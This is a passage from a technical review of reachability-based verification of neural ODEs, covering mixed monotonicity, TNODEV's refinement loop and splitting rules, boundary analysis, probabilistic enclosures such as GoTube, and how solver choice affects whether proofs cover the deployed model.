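Suppose the slope of f in xⱼ lies between −1 and 2. Its sign varies, so f itself can't be used as g. Step 2 adds 1·(xⱼ − yⱼ). The slope in xⱼ then lies between 0 and 3 and the slope in yⱼ is −1, as the conditions require. The added term is zero when x = y, so g(x, x) = f(x) still holds.

These shifts widen the result. During the simulation, xⱼ − yⱼ is minus the width of the box in direction j, so a shift pushes the lower bound down, and the upper bound up, at a rate of αᵢⱼ times that width. Coogan gives the example dx₁/dt = x₂² + 2, dx₂/dt = x₁ with the box [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5]. Everywhere in this box, x₁ rises at a rate of at least 2. The slope of the first equation in x₂ is 2x₂. Bounding this slope over the initial box alone gives a shift of 1, and the lower bound on x₁ starts out rising at a rate of 1.25. Bounding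 it over [−5, 5] × [−5, 5] gives a shift of 10, and the lower bound starts out falling at a rate of 7.75.

Step 3 leaves a small gap in the guarantee. The theorem is about the exact solution of the doubled system, but Meyer and colleagues solve the equations with Runge–Kutta methods and state that TIRA neglects the resulting errors.

### Do the Jacobian bounds need a tube?

TNODEV takes the tube in step 1 from CORA and uses it only to bound slopes, so a coarse tube may be good enough. This keeps the method from being circular, even though a tube up to time T already includes an enclosure of the final set. A tube for the whole input set is also valid for each part of it, so a verifier that splits the set could reuse the tube when it repeats the computation.

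For many networks the tube isn't strictly necessary. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1 everywhere. For f(x) = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, this means that

Jᵢⱼ = Σₖ (W₂)ᵢₖ sₖ (W₁)ₖⱼ, with every sₖ between 0 and 1

The sum of the negative products (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ is then a lower bound on Jᵢⱼ for all states, and the sum of the positive ones is an upper bound. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) uses the same property for ordinary networks. To add a new activation function, the user supplies the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest.

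Global bounds can be much looser. Suppose two hidden neurons contribute products of 3 and −3 to one entry. Globally, the entry lies between −3 and 3, so step 2 adds a shift of 3. Now suppose that within the tube, the first neuron's input stays between −0.5 and 0.5 and the second's stays above 3, where tanh is almost flat. The entry then lies between 2.33 and 3 and needs no shift.

In one published benchmark, the fixed-point attractor (FPA), the tube makes no difference. The FPA is a neural ODE with five variables and right-hand side τx + W tanh(x), where τ = −10⁻⁶. Its off-diagonal Jacobian entries are Wᵢⱼ times the slope of tanh at xⱼ. That slope is always positive, so each entry has the sign of Wᵢⱼ in every state. Step 2 therefore adds no shifts, and g is the same whether the bounds are global or come from CORA's tube.

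### A quarter turn

The circle equation dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ has constant slopes of −1 and 1, so it needs no shifts either. Step 2 only replaces x₂ by y₂ in the first equation. The doubled system is

dx₁/dt = −y₂, dx₂/dt = x₁, dy₁/dt = −x₂, dy₂/dt = y₁

Let w₁ = y₁ − x₁ and w₂ = y₂ − x₂ be the widths of the box. Subtracting the equations gives

dw₁/dt = w₂, dw₂/dt = w₁

If the input box is square, both widths of the computed box grow as e^t. For example, the input box [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1] has widths of 0.2. After a quarter turn, at t = π/2, the doubled system gives approximately [−0.48, 0.48] × [0.52, 1.48]. The true reachable set is the box [−0.1, 0.1] × [0.9, 1.1], which is the same size as the input box, so the computed box is about 4.8 times too wide in both directions.

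After a full turn the factor is e^(2π), the limit that the re-enclosed square in the wrapping example approached as its steps shrank. Coogan explains that every system with a Lipschitz f has a tightest decomposition function, in which the lower bound xᵢ changes at a rate equal to the smallest value of fᵢ on the face of the current box where variable i equals xᵢ. The g above is that function for the circle equation, so no other choice of g would give a smaller factor.

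For any linear equation dx/dt = Ax, this g makes the widths follow dw/dt = A*w, where A* is A with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. The method is exact when the off-diagonal entries of A are non-negative, as with the two rooms. It can overestimate the widths when influences of opposite sign would partly cancel, because it adds their magnitudes.

Computed bounds can diverge even when the real system is stable. Jaulin simulated a pendulum with friction whose starting position and speed were known to within 0.01. The pendulum settles down, but the bounds diverged over six units of time. Near the resting position, their widths follow dw₁/dt = w₂, dw₂/dt = w₁ − w₂, so they grow roughly as e^(0.62t). Jaulin's remedy is a coordinate frame that moves with a central trajectory and turns and stretches with the linearised flow, so the box only has to contain deviations within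 that frame. With this frame, the bounds settled near the resting position in a run of 20 time units. However, the frame is an n × n matrix that also has to be integrated, which would add about 457,000 variables for the 676-variable ODE block of the smaller MNIST classifier.

### When the boxes outgrow the tube

A box that grows this fast can leave the tube over which step 1 bounded the Jacobian. Coogan's guarantee applies only while the doubled system stays in the region where those bounds hold. Outside that region, g may no longer meet its conditions, and the result may not enclose every trajectory.

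This happens, for example, if we add a third variable to the circle equation with dx₃/dt = φ(x₁). Here φ(s) = s for s between −1.5 and 1.5, φ(s) = 3 − s above 1.5, and φ(s) = −3 − s below −1.5. A small ReLU network can represent φ exactly. The initial values of x₁ and x₂ can be anywhere in [−1, 1], and x₃ starts at 0. The rotating square never goes beyond |x₁| = 1.42, so a tight tube gives φ a slope of exactly 1, and step 2 adds no shift. After a quarter turn, x₃ equals x₁(0) − x₂(0), which covers the whole interval [−2, 2]. But by then the doubled system's bounds on x₁ have reached ±4.81, far into the range where φ has slope −1. The method returns [−0.69, 0.69] for x₃ and misses most of the reachable values.

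The three steps, as Sayed and colleagues describe them, don't include a check for this. This omission doesn't make any published verdict wrong, and the problem can't arise in the FPA benchmark because the signs hold everywhere. For other models, a verifier should either confirm that the boxes stay inside the tube's box or use global Jacobian bounds.

Another option is to drop the Jacobian bounds. Jaulin encloses fᵢ directly on the faces of the current box, then moves each lower face at the lower bound and each upper face at the upper bound. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) applies a similar method to ordinary networks in control loops, where a network verifier such as CROWN can supply bounds that hold on the current box. Such bounds are valid wherever the doubled system goes and need no tube, but the solver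 has to recompute them throughout the simulation.

One could also train the network to have a good g. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two monotone subnetworks, which gives a decomposition function directly. Some decompositions of a function give tighter enclosures than others. On [0, 2], the function 1 − |x − 1| takes values from 0 to 1. Written as x − 2max(x − 1, 0), it yields the enclosure [−2, 2], and written as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0), it yields [−1, 1], the narrowest possible here for a difference of monotone functions. Fingerhut and colleagues add the size of the enclosure to the training loss, and in their experiments training brought it to within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum for such differences. Their networks are ordinary ones, not neural ODEs, but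 if the f of a neural ODE had this form, step 1 would be unnecessary.

### Bounding the flow map instead of f

TIRA also includes sampled-data mixed monotonicity, which applies the same idea directly to the flow map Φ(T, ·). It replaces the Jacobian of f with the sensitivity matrix S, whose entry Sᵢⱼ is the rate at which the final value of variable i changes with the starting value of variable j. For each variable i, the method picks the corner of the input box that should make the final value smallest and the opposite corner, which should make it largest. It simulates the original system from both corners and widens the result wherever the sign of a sensitivity is uncertain. For n variables, this takes up to 2n simulations.

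For the quarter turn, the sensitivities are exactly −1, 1 and 0, and the method returns the true set [−0.1, 0.1] × [0.9, 1.1]. The bound is tight whenever no sensitivity changes sign over the input box.

The hard part is bounding S. TIRA can do this with interval arithmetic, which is rigorous but tends to give very wide bounds because it starts from global bounds on the Jacobian. It can also simulate sample points and then search for others that violate the resulting bounds. According to Meyer and colleagues, this gives much better bounds but no formal guarantee. TIRA uses this sampling method by default for continuous-time systems when the user supplies no information about the Jacobian or the sensitivities, so its boxes aren't always guaranteed to contain every reachable state. *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity* (2019) makes the sampling rigorous by bounding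 how fast S can change between sample points, but in general the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Meyer and colleagues compared the methods on models of road traffic. With 99 variables, continuous-time mixed monotonicity took 4.4 seconds on a laptop. The sampled-data method took 338 seconds, 332 of them for the interval arithmetic for S. In a three-variable version, CORA covered only 18.3 of the 30 seconds of traffic in five hours of computing, while the continuous-time method covered all 30 in 0.05 seconds. The input set was large, and most of CORA's settings came from an unrelated example. Meyer and colleagues think better settings might have helped.

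### Why smaller time steps may gain nothing

Computing a mixed-monotonicity box at time T/2 and restarting from its corners helps only if new Jacobian bounds for the second half lead to a smaller shift. With the same bounds, the final box is the same, because the doubled system is an ordinary differential equation and restarting it from the point it had reached doesn't change where it ends up. In CORA, by contrast, the linearisation error shrinks with the time step.

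In their 2025 experiments, Sayed and colleagues found exactly the same tightness with and without intermediate steps, on both the spiral and the FPA. On the spiral, the version with intermediate steps took 96 times as long. The FPA's tightness had to be the same because its g never changes. For the spiral, the identical figures suggest that any new bounds the program computed made no useful difference.

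Intermediate steps do change the result of the sampled-data method, sometimes for the worse. Shorter steps make the sensitivities easier to bound, but each new box reintroduces the wrapping effect, which the single quarter-turn step above avoided. In the same experiments, intermediate steps made the result almost twice as loose on the spiral. On the FPA, they improved two of three projections and worsened the third.

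### Following only the boundary

The remaining variant shrinks the input set. The flow map is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and has a continuous inverse, found by running the differential equation backwards. If a point p is in the interior of the input set X₀, then a small ball around p also lies in X₀. Because the inverse is continuous, the flow carries the ball's interior to an open region around Φ(T, p) that lies entirely in the reachable set R, so Φ(T, p) is in the interior of R. The same argument in reverse shows that interior points of R come only from interior points of X₀. The boundary of X₀ must therefore map onto the boundary of R.

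If the safe set S is convex, such as a box, showing that the boundary of R lies in S is enough to prove safety. Suppose the whole boundary lies in S but some point of R doesn't. Some ray from that point never meets S. Since R is bounded, the ray must leave R at a boundary point outside S, which contradicts the assumption.

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, turned this argument into a verification method and ran it on neural ODEs with CORA's zonotopes. They require S to be simply connected, meaning that any loop in S can shrink to a point without leaving S. This rules out holes in the plane, but not cavities in three dimensions. For example, a thick hollow shell is simply connected, but it can contain the boundary of a solid ball whose centre lies in the cavity. The region outside S must instead be in one piece, as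 it is for the boxes and half-space regions in these benchmarks.

Liang and colleagues proved safety on the nonlinear spiral, with inputs in [1.5, 2.5] × [−0.5, 0.5] and a horizon of six time units, by cutting the boundary of the input set into 16 pieces. This took 221 seconds. Cutting the full input set into 16 parts left the result unknown, while cutting it into 49 parts proved safety in 671 seconds. They also applied their method to the twelve-variable cartpole.

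Each face of the input box is a box with one width equal to zero, so mixed monotonicity can bound all the faces of an n-dimensional box with 2n runs of the doubled system. In the quarter-turn example, the four faces together give a box of width 0.70, compared with 0.96 for the full input box and 0.2 for the true set. The faces are still as long as the original box, and they stretch as they turn. Using the same number of runs on the four quarters of the input box would give a width of 0.58. The boundary method becomes more attractive in higher dimensions, because halving every side produces 2ⁿ parts, while a box has only 2n faces.

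In the 2025 experiments, following only the boundary with continuous-time mixed monotonicity halved the looseness score on the spiral, from 24.59 to 12.05. It didn't change the score on the FPA, even though it required ten runs instead of one. The final box has to contain the results for all the faces, so a single face with a loose bound can cancel the gain. The sampled-data results didn't change on either system, presumably because that method only simulates corners, and the faces have the same corners as the full box.

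A GNODE as a whole is usually not invertible, because its other layers change the number of coordinates. Liang and colleagues point out that the method still applies to an invertible section in the middle of a network. The verifier must then fill in the enclosure of the boundary to cover the interior before the next layer. In the smaller MNIST classifier, a box of inputs to the ODE block would have 1,352 faces.

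## How does a verifier get from a reachable set to a verdict?

A mixed-monotonicity box is quick to compute but often too wide to fit inside the safe set S, even when every reachable state lies in S. When a box fails the check, TNODEV cuts the input set into smaller boxes, called cells, and computes a new enclosure for each one. This process, called refinement, helps because narrower cells lead to narrower enclosures.

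### The loop

The algorithm that Sayed and colleagues give for TNODEV starts with a round of simulations and then goes into a loop:

1. Simulate the model from the corners of the input set X₀, its centre and some random points. If a trajectory violates the property, stop and return FALSIFIED with that trajectory.
2. Put X₀ into a queue as the only cell.
3. Take a cell from the queue, enclose its reachable set, and check the enclosure against the property.
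4. If the enclosure passes, mark the cell as proved. Otherwise cut the cell in half along one coordinate and put both halves into the queue.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. Return SAFE once the queue is empty, or UNKNOWN if the budget runs out first. In the experiments on safe sets, the budget was 5,000 iterations and 120 minutes.

The quarter turn from the previous section illustrates the loop. The input box [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1] has sides of 0.2, and so does the true reachable set, but the computed box is 0.96 wide. Let S be [−0.2, 0.2] × [0.8, 1.2]. S is only 0.4 wide, so the computed box does not fit into it. Halving both sides of the input box gives four cells with enclosures 0.48 wide, which are still too big. Halving them again gives 16 cells with enclosures 0.24 wide, and all 16 fit into S.

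### Why SAFE is a proof

At every moment of the run, the proved cells and the queued cells together cover X₀. This holds at the start, when the queue contains X₀ itself. Marking a cell as proved doesn't change what the two groups cover together, and neither does a split, because the two halves cover the cell they replace. Once the queue is empty, the proved cells must therefore cover X₀ on their own. Any input u in X₀ then lies in some proved cell C, and

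Φ(T, u) ∈ Φ(T, C) ⊆ Ω(C) ⊆ S

where Ω(C) is the enclosure computed for C. So the property holds for every input.

This argument doesn't depend on the order of the cells or the direction of the cuts, so a bad splitting rule can waste time and lead to UNKNOWN, but it can't make a SAFE verdict wrong. An invalid enclosure can make it wrong, so the verdict is only as reliable as the reachability code. Qian and Platzer note that few reachability algorithms have themselves been formally verified.

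Refinement doesn't prove every true property. The width of a mixed-monotonicity box is at most a fixed multiple of the cell's width, so small enough cells will pass if all reachable states keep some minimum distance from the edge of S and the splitting rule keeps shortening every side that affects the box's width. But if the reachable set touches the edge of S, cells near the point of contact may fail at any size.

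### What the simulations can miss

For a linear neural ODE and a convex S, checking the corners of X₀ is enough to reach a verdict. The flow map is affine, so the reachable set is the convex hull of the corners' final states, and it lies in S if those states do. The linear spiral meets these conditions, so apart from numerical error, four simulations settle it without the loop, and it serves only as a test of the loop.

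Nonlinear models can hide a violation between the samples. Suppose x₁ stays constant, x₂ starts at 0, and

dx₂/dt = max(0, 1 − 10|x₁ − 0.3|)

which a small ReLU network can represent exactly. Let x₁ range over [−1, 1], let T be 1, and let the property be x₂ ≤ 0.5. Only inputs with x₁ between 0.25 and 0.35 violate it, which is 5% of the range. Both ends and the centre look safe, and ten random samples miss the violation with a probability of about 60%. TNODEV's algorithm simulates only at the beginning. After a miss, a sound verifier can't return SAFE, so TNODEV would go on splitting until the budget ran out.

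Testing each cell that fails would avoid this. In the example, four halvings lead to the cell 0.25 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.375, whose centre violates the property. *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general toolbox of the same name for verifying neural networks. According to its documentation (Intelligent Control Lab, *Solvers*), the toolbox looks for a counterexample whenever an enclosure fails the check. Another page (Intelligent Control Lab, *Flow*) explains that the enclosure alone can disprove a property if it lies wholly outside S, because every input in the cell then violates the property. TNODEV's algorithm has no such test.

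All six safe-set properties in TNODEV's experiments are true, so those runs don't measure how reliably its simulations find violations.

### How many reachability calls a proof takes

Every call in the loop either proves a cell or leads to a split. Each split adds one cell, so getting from one cell to m cells takes m − 1 failed calls. Proving the final m cells takes another m calls, for a total of 2m − 1. The quarter turn needs 31 calls for its 16 cells if the loop always cuts the widest side. TNODEV's run on the linear spiral with the same rule also ended with 16 cells after 31 iterations.

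All fourteen SAFE results of Sayed and colleagues fit this formula. Their published algorithm increments its counter once per batch of cells, but the fit shows that each reported iteration corresponds to a single cell. The limit of 5,000 iterations therefore allows at most 2,500 proved cells.

That isn't many in higher dimensions. If the cells have to be four times narrower in every direction, a system with two variables needs 16 cells, one with five needs 1,024, and one with twelve needs almost 17 million. Halving each side of a twelve-dimensional box just once produces 4,096 cells, which already exceeds the limit. Longer horizons make the problem worse because each further quarter turn multiplies the width of the computed box by another 4.8. Bournez and colleagues, whose hardness results are for discretised neural ODEs, argue that complete verifiers slow down with integration time because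 the problem is hard, not because the solvers are weak.

These figures assume that every coordinate needs the same amount of splitting. Often only a few coordinates matter, and a splitting rule that finds them can avoid most of the work. On the twelve-variable cartpole, a better rule reduced the number of cells from 1,019 to 32.

### Three rules for choosing the cut

TNODEV offers three splitting rules. The naive rule splits the cell along the coordinate i with the largest half-width rᵢ, which needs no further computation.

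The most-sensitive-input-radius rule (MSIR) also considers how strongly each coordinate acts on the system. It computes bounds Lₖᵢ ≤ Jₖᵢ ≤ Uₖᵢ on the Jacobian of f over the cell and cuts the coordinate with the largest score

sᵢ = rᵢ · maxₖ max(|Lₖᵢ|, |Uₖᵢ|)

Computing the score takes one pass of interval arithmetic through the network's Jacobian, which requires much less compute than a reachability call. The score measures a coordinate's effect on the velocity, not the final state, so it can be too low for a coordinate that acts mainly through other coordinates.

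The interval-norm-gradient rule (ING) works with the enclosure itself. Let w(C) be the sum of the enclosure's widths over all coordinates. The rule moves the cell a small distance δ along coordinate j without changing its size, computes a new enclosure, and estimates

gⱼ = (w(C moved by δ along j) − w(C)) / δ

It then splits the coordinate with the largest |gⱼ|. With n variables, each split takes n extra reachability calls, which the iteration count does not include.

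### Results on the spiral and the attractor

For both versions of the spiral, Sayed and colleagues used the input and safe sets of the linear example in the first section. For the five-variable fixed-point attractor (FPA), X₀ and S had these ranges:

| Variable | Range in X₀ | Range in S |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.01 to 0.01 | −1.29 to −1.23 |
| x₂ | −0.59587 to −0.57587 | −0.70 to −0.59 |
| x₃ | 0.79 to 0.81 | −0.75 to −0.72 |
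| x₄ | 0.51323 to 0.53323 | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| x₅ | 0.69 to 0.71 | 2.38 to 2.46 |

The three rules gave these results:

| System | Rule | Proved cells | Iterations | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | Naive | 16 | 31 | 6.79 s | SAFE |
| Linear spiral | MSIR | 15 | 29 | 6.50 s | SAFE |
| Linear spiral | ING | 242 | 5,000 | 13.16 min | UNKNOWN |
| Nonlinear spiral | Naive | 3 | 5 | 15.60 s | SAFE |
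| Nonlinear spiral | MSIR | 2 | 3 | 10.78 s | SAFE |
| Nonlinear spiral | ING | 6 | 11 | 46.96 s | SAFE |
| FPA | Naive | 9 | 17 | 53.78 s | SAFE |
| FPA | MSIR | 5 | 9 | 34.50 s | SAFE |
| FPA | ING | 2 | 3 | 53.78 s | SAFE |

MSIR was the fastest rule on all three systems, and Sayed and colleagues recommend it as the default. It saved only one cell on each spiral compared with the naive rule. The difference is larger on the FPA, probably because the first two columns of the model's weight matrix W are zero, so x₁ and x₂ have no effect on the other variables. MSIR gives x₁ and x₂ scores close to zero and doesn't cut along them. The naive rule must cut each side of X₀ once before cutting any side twice, because all five sides are equally wide. A cut along x₁ or x₂ doesn't tighten the bounds on the other three variables, and it doubles the number of cells that still need work.

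ING and the naive rule have the same time on the FPA to the hundredth of a second, although ING made eight reachability calls, counting the five extra ones, and the naive rule made 17. One of the two times may be a copying error. On the nonlinear spiral, the naive rule made two more calls than MSIR and took 4.8 seconds longer, or about 2.4 seconds per extra call. A single call took 0.30 seconds in a separate speed test, so multiplying that time by the number of calls would badly underestimate the time for a proof.

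### Why ING failed on the linear spiral

Sayed and colleagues attribute ING's failure to local gradient estimates that can get stuck in poor splitting choices. The formula points to a more specific cause. For a linear system, the widths of the computed box follow dw/dt = A*w, which doesn't depend on the cell's position. Moving the cell therefore leaves w(C) unchanged, so every gⱼ is zero apart from rounding and solver error, and ING was choosing between two coordinates based on that error.

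Random choices alone probably did not cause the failure, since they would eventually have shortened both sides. More likely, the noise or the tie-breaking made the rule keep cutting the same side. In the quarter-turn example, cutting only the first side can never bring the enclosure's width below 0.46, so no cell would ever fit into S. ING's score leaves out rᵢ, so the rule can keep cutting a side that is already very short.

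The run's numbers fit this explanation. Of its 5,000 calls, 242 proved a cell and 4,758 led to a split, which left 4,517 cells in the queue. The naive rule had proved the same property with 16 cells. The 242 proofs are still valid for the inputs they cover, but the table doesn't show what share of X₀ that is. ModelVerification.jl has an option to report it.

The linear spiral didn't need refinement. TNODEV also contains an exact method for linear ODEs that returns the smallest box around the reachable set, but Sayed and colleagues used it only inside image classifiers. Because the property is true and S is a box, the smallest box would have fit inside S on the first call.

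On the FPA, a cell's position does affect the width of its enclosure, because the slope of tanh changes with x₃, x₄ and x₅. Moving the cell along x₁ or x₂ has no effect. ING therefore had a real signal to follow and needed only one cut, compared with four for MSIR and eight for the naive rule. But one lucky cut is weak evidence for the rule. On the nonlinear spiral, where the signal is also real, ING needed more cells than either alternative, and it returned UNKNOWN on the cartpole and both cruise-control models. Estimating how w(C) changes with the cell's width instead of its position would be closer to what a split does. Sayed and colleagues plan to look for a more robust gradient rule.

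### Is TNODEV the first verifier of this kind?

Sayed and colleagues believe TNODEV is the first sound verifier for neural ODEs to combine reachability, falsification and iterative refinement in a single pipeline. They say existing tools "provide only a single reachability call".

For ordinary networks, this combination is standard and is called branch and bound. A verifier can split the input set, or it can split on a ReLU neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to the neuron as separate cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses ReLU splitting because it works better when the input has many dimensions. The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, so practical tools set a time limit and return an inconclusive answer when they reach it. Some tools also reuse results from earlier subproblems. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned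 Conflicts* (2026), the verifier records combinations of cases it has ruled out for a cell and reuses them for the cell's parts.

ReLU splitting doesn't carry over easily to neural ODEs. In an ordinary network, each neuron computes one value per input, so the list of cases is finite. In a neural ODE, the input to a neuron changes continuously and can switch sign many times before time T. The list becomes finite again if the solver takes fixed steps, because the model can then be unrolled into an ordinary network, as *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) points out. But the proof then covers only the solver's steps.

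ModelVerification.jl is the most serious challenge to the claim. Wei and colleagues print a short program that verifies a neural ODE with a Taylor method, breadth-first search and bisection of the input set. The program uses the input set [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1], the safe set [0.2, 2.8] × [2.2, 3.2] and up to ten iterations. The toolbox also includes adversarial attacks, which search for counterexamples. Intelligent Control Lab's *Branching* lists a splitting rule based on input gradients, which is a precedent for sensitivity-based splitting.

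By 2024 a toolbox had at least a design for refining neural ODEs, but it is less clear whether it worked. Wei and colleagues report results for residual networks and an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark but none for neural ODEs, and the online documentation, which is still under construction, lists seven solvers, none of them for ODEs. Liang and colleagues had also verified the nonlinear spiral in 2022 by splitting the input set, but they used fixed partitions rather than a loop that splits only the cells that fail. The claim that existing tools offer only a single call is therefore too strong, though TNODEV appears to be the first tool with published neural ODE proofs from an automatic loop of this kind.

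Two related verifiers have appeared since June 2026, and neither does the same job. NNV3 supports neural ODEs and can generate counterexamples, but the features that Tumlin and colleagues list don't include refinement of the input set. CLIPPER, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, introduced for neural network controllers, has a more advanced form of refinement than TNODEV. It can split the states at intermediate times and the controller's neurons as well as the inputs, and it preserves the relations between variables from one time step to the next. But it works in discrete time, with the update

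xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B u(xₜ) + ε) δ

where F describes the physical system, u is the controller, B is a fixed matrix that applies the controller's commands, ε is a bounded disturbance and δ is the time step. Its proofs are about this sequence of Euler steps and not about the continuous flow.

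## Does the proof cover the model that actually runs?

TNODEV, CORA and NNV are designed to enclose the exact solution of the differential equation. The program inside a controller or a camera instead calls a numerical solver, which evaluates the network f at a limited number of times and rounds every result. A property proved for the exact solution can therefore fail for the deployed model. The verifier's own numerical errors can also make a proof slightly wrong about the exact solution. Some other tools are designed to give less certain results because this makes it possible to analyze a model over a much longer time span.

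### Enclosures that hold with 99% confidence

*On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* introduced Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), which starts from a ball of inputs. For each time of interest, SLR searches for the input whose trajectory is then furthest from the trajectory of the ball's centre. The ball of that radius around the centre's position at that time contains every reachable state. SLR measures distance in stretched coordinates, so its enclosures are ellipsoids in the original coordinates. SLR only has to search the surface of the input ball, because the flow maps boundary points to boundary points.

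1. Draw a random point on the surface and follow the gradient to a nearby input where the distance is locally largest.
2. Record m, the largest distance found so far.
3. Around each visited point, with distance d, mark a cap of the surface with radius (μm − d)/λ. Here μ is a tolerance slightly above 1, and λ is an upper bound on how fast the distance can change across the cap. No input in the cap can have a distance above μm.
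4. Stop once the caps contain the worst input with a probability of at least 1 − γ, and use μm as the radius of the enclosure.

Each cap is rigorous if λ and the computed distances are. Only step 4 involves chance, and covering the whole surface with caps would remove it, but the number of caps needed grows rapidly with the number of state variables. With two state variables and caps of radius δ₀/10, the surface is a circle, one cap covers 3.2% of it, and 143 random caps contain the worst input with 99% probability. With twelve variables, a cap of the same radius covers about a trillionth of the surface, and reaching the same probability takes about four trillion caps.

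Raising the confidence requires comparatively few extra samples, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ. Going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence triples that number.

Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, implemented SLR and found it too slow even for a small model of a steered car. Part of the cost came from the interval arithmetic that bounds λ. Their own method, GoTube, replaces this bound with a statistical estimate. It measures how strongly the flow stretches small distances at each sample point, estimates from all samples how quickly this stretching factor changes, and chooses the cap radius r so that

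λr + Δr² = μm − d

where λ is now the stretching factor at the sample point and Δ is the estimated rate of change. GoTube also drops the gradient search and simulates large batches of random points in parallel.

With 20,000 samples and μ = 1.1, GoTube enclosed 40 seconds of the car's motion at 99% confidence. The enclosures of three deterministic tools, Flow\*, CAPD and LRT-NG, diverged at around 20 seconds. On a cartpole with a continuous-time neural controller, GoTube covered ten seconds. LRT-NG covered one second but not ten, and the other deterministic tools failed even at one second.

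GoTube's guarantee is weaker than SLR's because its caps hold only with some probability and its theorems concern the largest distance among a finite number of points in the ball. If the flow stretches a region so narrow that no sample lands in it, the estimate of Δ misses that stretching. Both methods also compute their trajectories with ordinary numerical solvers, so the confidence level does not account for solver error.

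The 99% probability refers to the algorithm's random samples, so at most one run in a hundred should return an enclosure that is too small. It doesn't mean that 99% of the inputs stay inside the enclosure.

The confidence level also applies to a single time step. SLR draws new samples at every step, and the paper carries the confidence level over to the whole tube without adjusting it. But if each of 100 independent enclosures has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. Setting γ to 0.0001 at each step restores 99% for the whole tube and only doubles the number of samples per step.

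Such a guarantee can be enough for comparing controller designs, or where rare mistakes are acceptable. If inputs arrive at random from a known distribution, simulation alone gives a useful bound. For example, if 20,000 random inputs all lead to safe outcomes, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way are unsafe. Neither kind of guarantee helps much against an adversary who searches for the rare failures, so that case needs a sound enclosure.

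### When a better solver makes the model worse

The exact flow of dx/dt = f(x) = −2x over time T = 1 multiplies every input by e⁻², or about 0.14, so a sound verifier can prove that positive inputs give positive outputs. A single Euler step computes x + f(x) = −x, which turns every positive input negative. If the deployed model uses that step, the proof doesn't cover it, because the proof is about the exact flow.

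Real training can produce such models because it adjusts the weights until the solver's output is right, whatever the exact flow does. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* on two synthetic tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained models with fixed step sizes, then kept the weights and switched to smaller steps or more accurate solvers. Models trained with large steps became much less accurate after the switch. On one synthetic task, the computed trajectories of such a model crossed, which exact solutions can't do.

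Below a critical step size, the choice of solver stopped mattering, as long as the new solver was at least as accurate as the one used in training. With Euler's method, the threshold fell between 9 and 16 evaluations of f on MNIST, between 17 and 33 on CIFAR-10, and between 65 and 129 on a synthetic task with concentric circles. Models trained with coarse steps were about as accurate as the others when tested with the solver used in training, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal that they depend on it. *ResNet After All*, the version published in 2021, calls this dependence arguably "a fatal breakdown of the Neural ODE concept".

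A one-dimensional example shows the cause. Suppose the training data come from dx/dt = −x, so the correct output at time 1 for input u is e⁻¹u, or about 0.37u. A model f(x) = −ax with a single Euler step returns (1 − a)u, so training gives a = 0.63. The Euler step then returns the correct output, but the exact flow of the trained model gives e^(−0.63)u, or about 0.53u.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) worked out the general case in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. When the data come from a true equation, training approximates a modified equation whose numerical solution matches the data. The learned f differs from the true one by at most a constant times hᵖ, plus a term for the remaining training error, where h is the step size and p is the order of the solver (1 for Euler's method, 2 for the midpoint method). The proof assumes very smooth functions and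 a short enough time span. In experiments on a pendulum, the error shrank in proportion to h^1.01 for Euler and h^1.97 for midpoint, close to the predicted rates.

A developer can test for the effect by running the trained model with a finer solver. Ott and colleagues built this test into training. Every 50 iterations, their algorithm compares the accuracy of two solvers on one batch and shortens the step if accuracy is clearly lower with the finer solver. On MNIST this gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for the best valid model from a search over fixed step sizes. Passing the test is good evidence that the effect is absent, but equal accuracy on a batch of images doesn't prove that the two solvers agree on every input in a verified set. A guarantee requires either a proof about the solver's steps or a bound on its error.

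### Verifying the solver's own steps

Unrolling the solver into an ordinary network requires fixed steps, but many neural ODEs use adaptive solvers, which choose each step size from an estimate of their current error. The step sizes therefore vary with the input, and a box of inputs can produce a continuous range of them. GAINS, the verifier introduced in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, avoids this by changing the solver.

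An adaptive solver computes each step with two methods of different accuracy. Let δ be the difference between the two results, divided by the permitted error. The modified solver has only three options, where α is a whole number such as 2 and p is again the order of the solver:

- If δ is above 1, reject the step and repeat it with step size h/α.
- If δ is at most α⁻ᵖ, accept the step and use αh for the next one.
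- Otherwise accept the step and keep h.

The number of possible step sequences is now finite but still grows exponentially with the time span. GAINS merges them into a graph in which each node stands for a time and a step size. Suppose T = 1, α = 2 and the first step size is 1/2. If the bounds on δ over the whole input box allow the step to be either accepted or rejected, GAINS follows acceptance to the node (1/2, 1/2) and rejection to the node (0, 1/4). When two paths arrive at the same time with the same step size, GAINS puts one box around both sets of states and continues from there. The number of solver steps to analyse then grows only slightly faster than T².

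Boxes alone are loose, so GAINS also bounds each output by linear functions of the input. Paths that meet can supply two different upper bounds, u₁ and u₂, and the verifier needs a single linear function above both. GAINS rewrites their maximum as

max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

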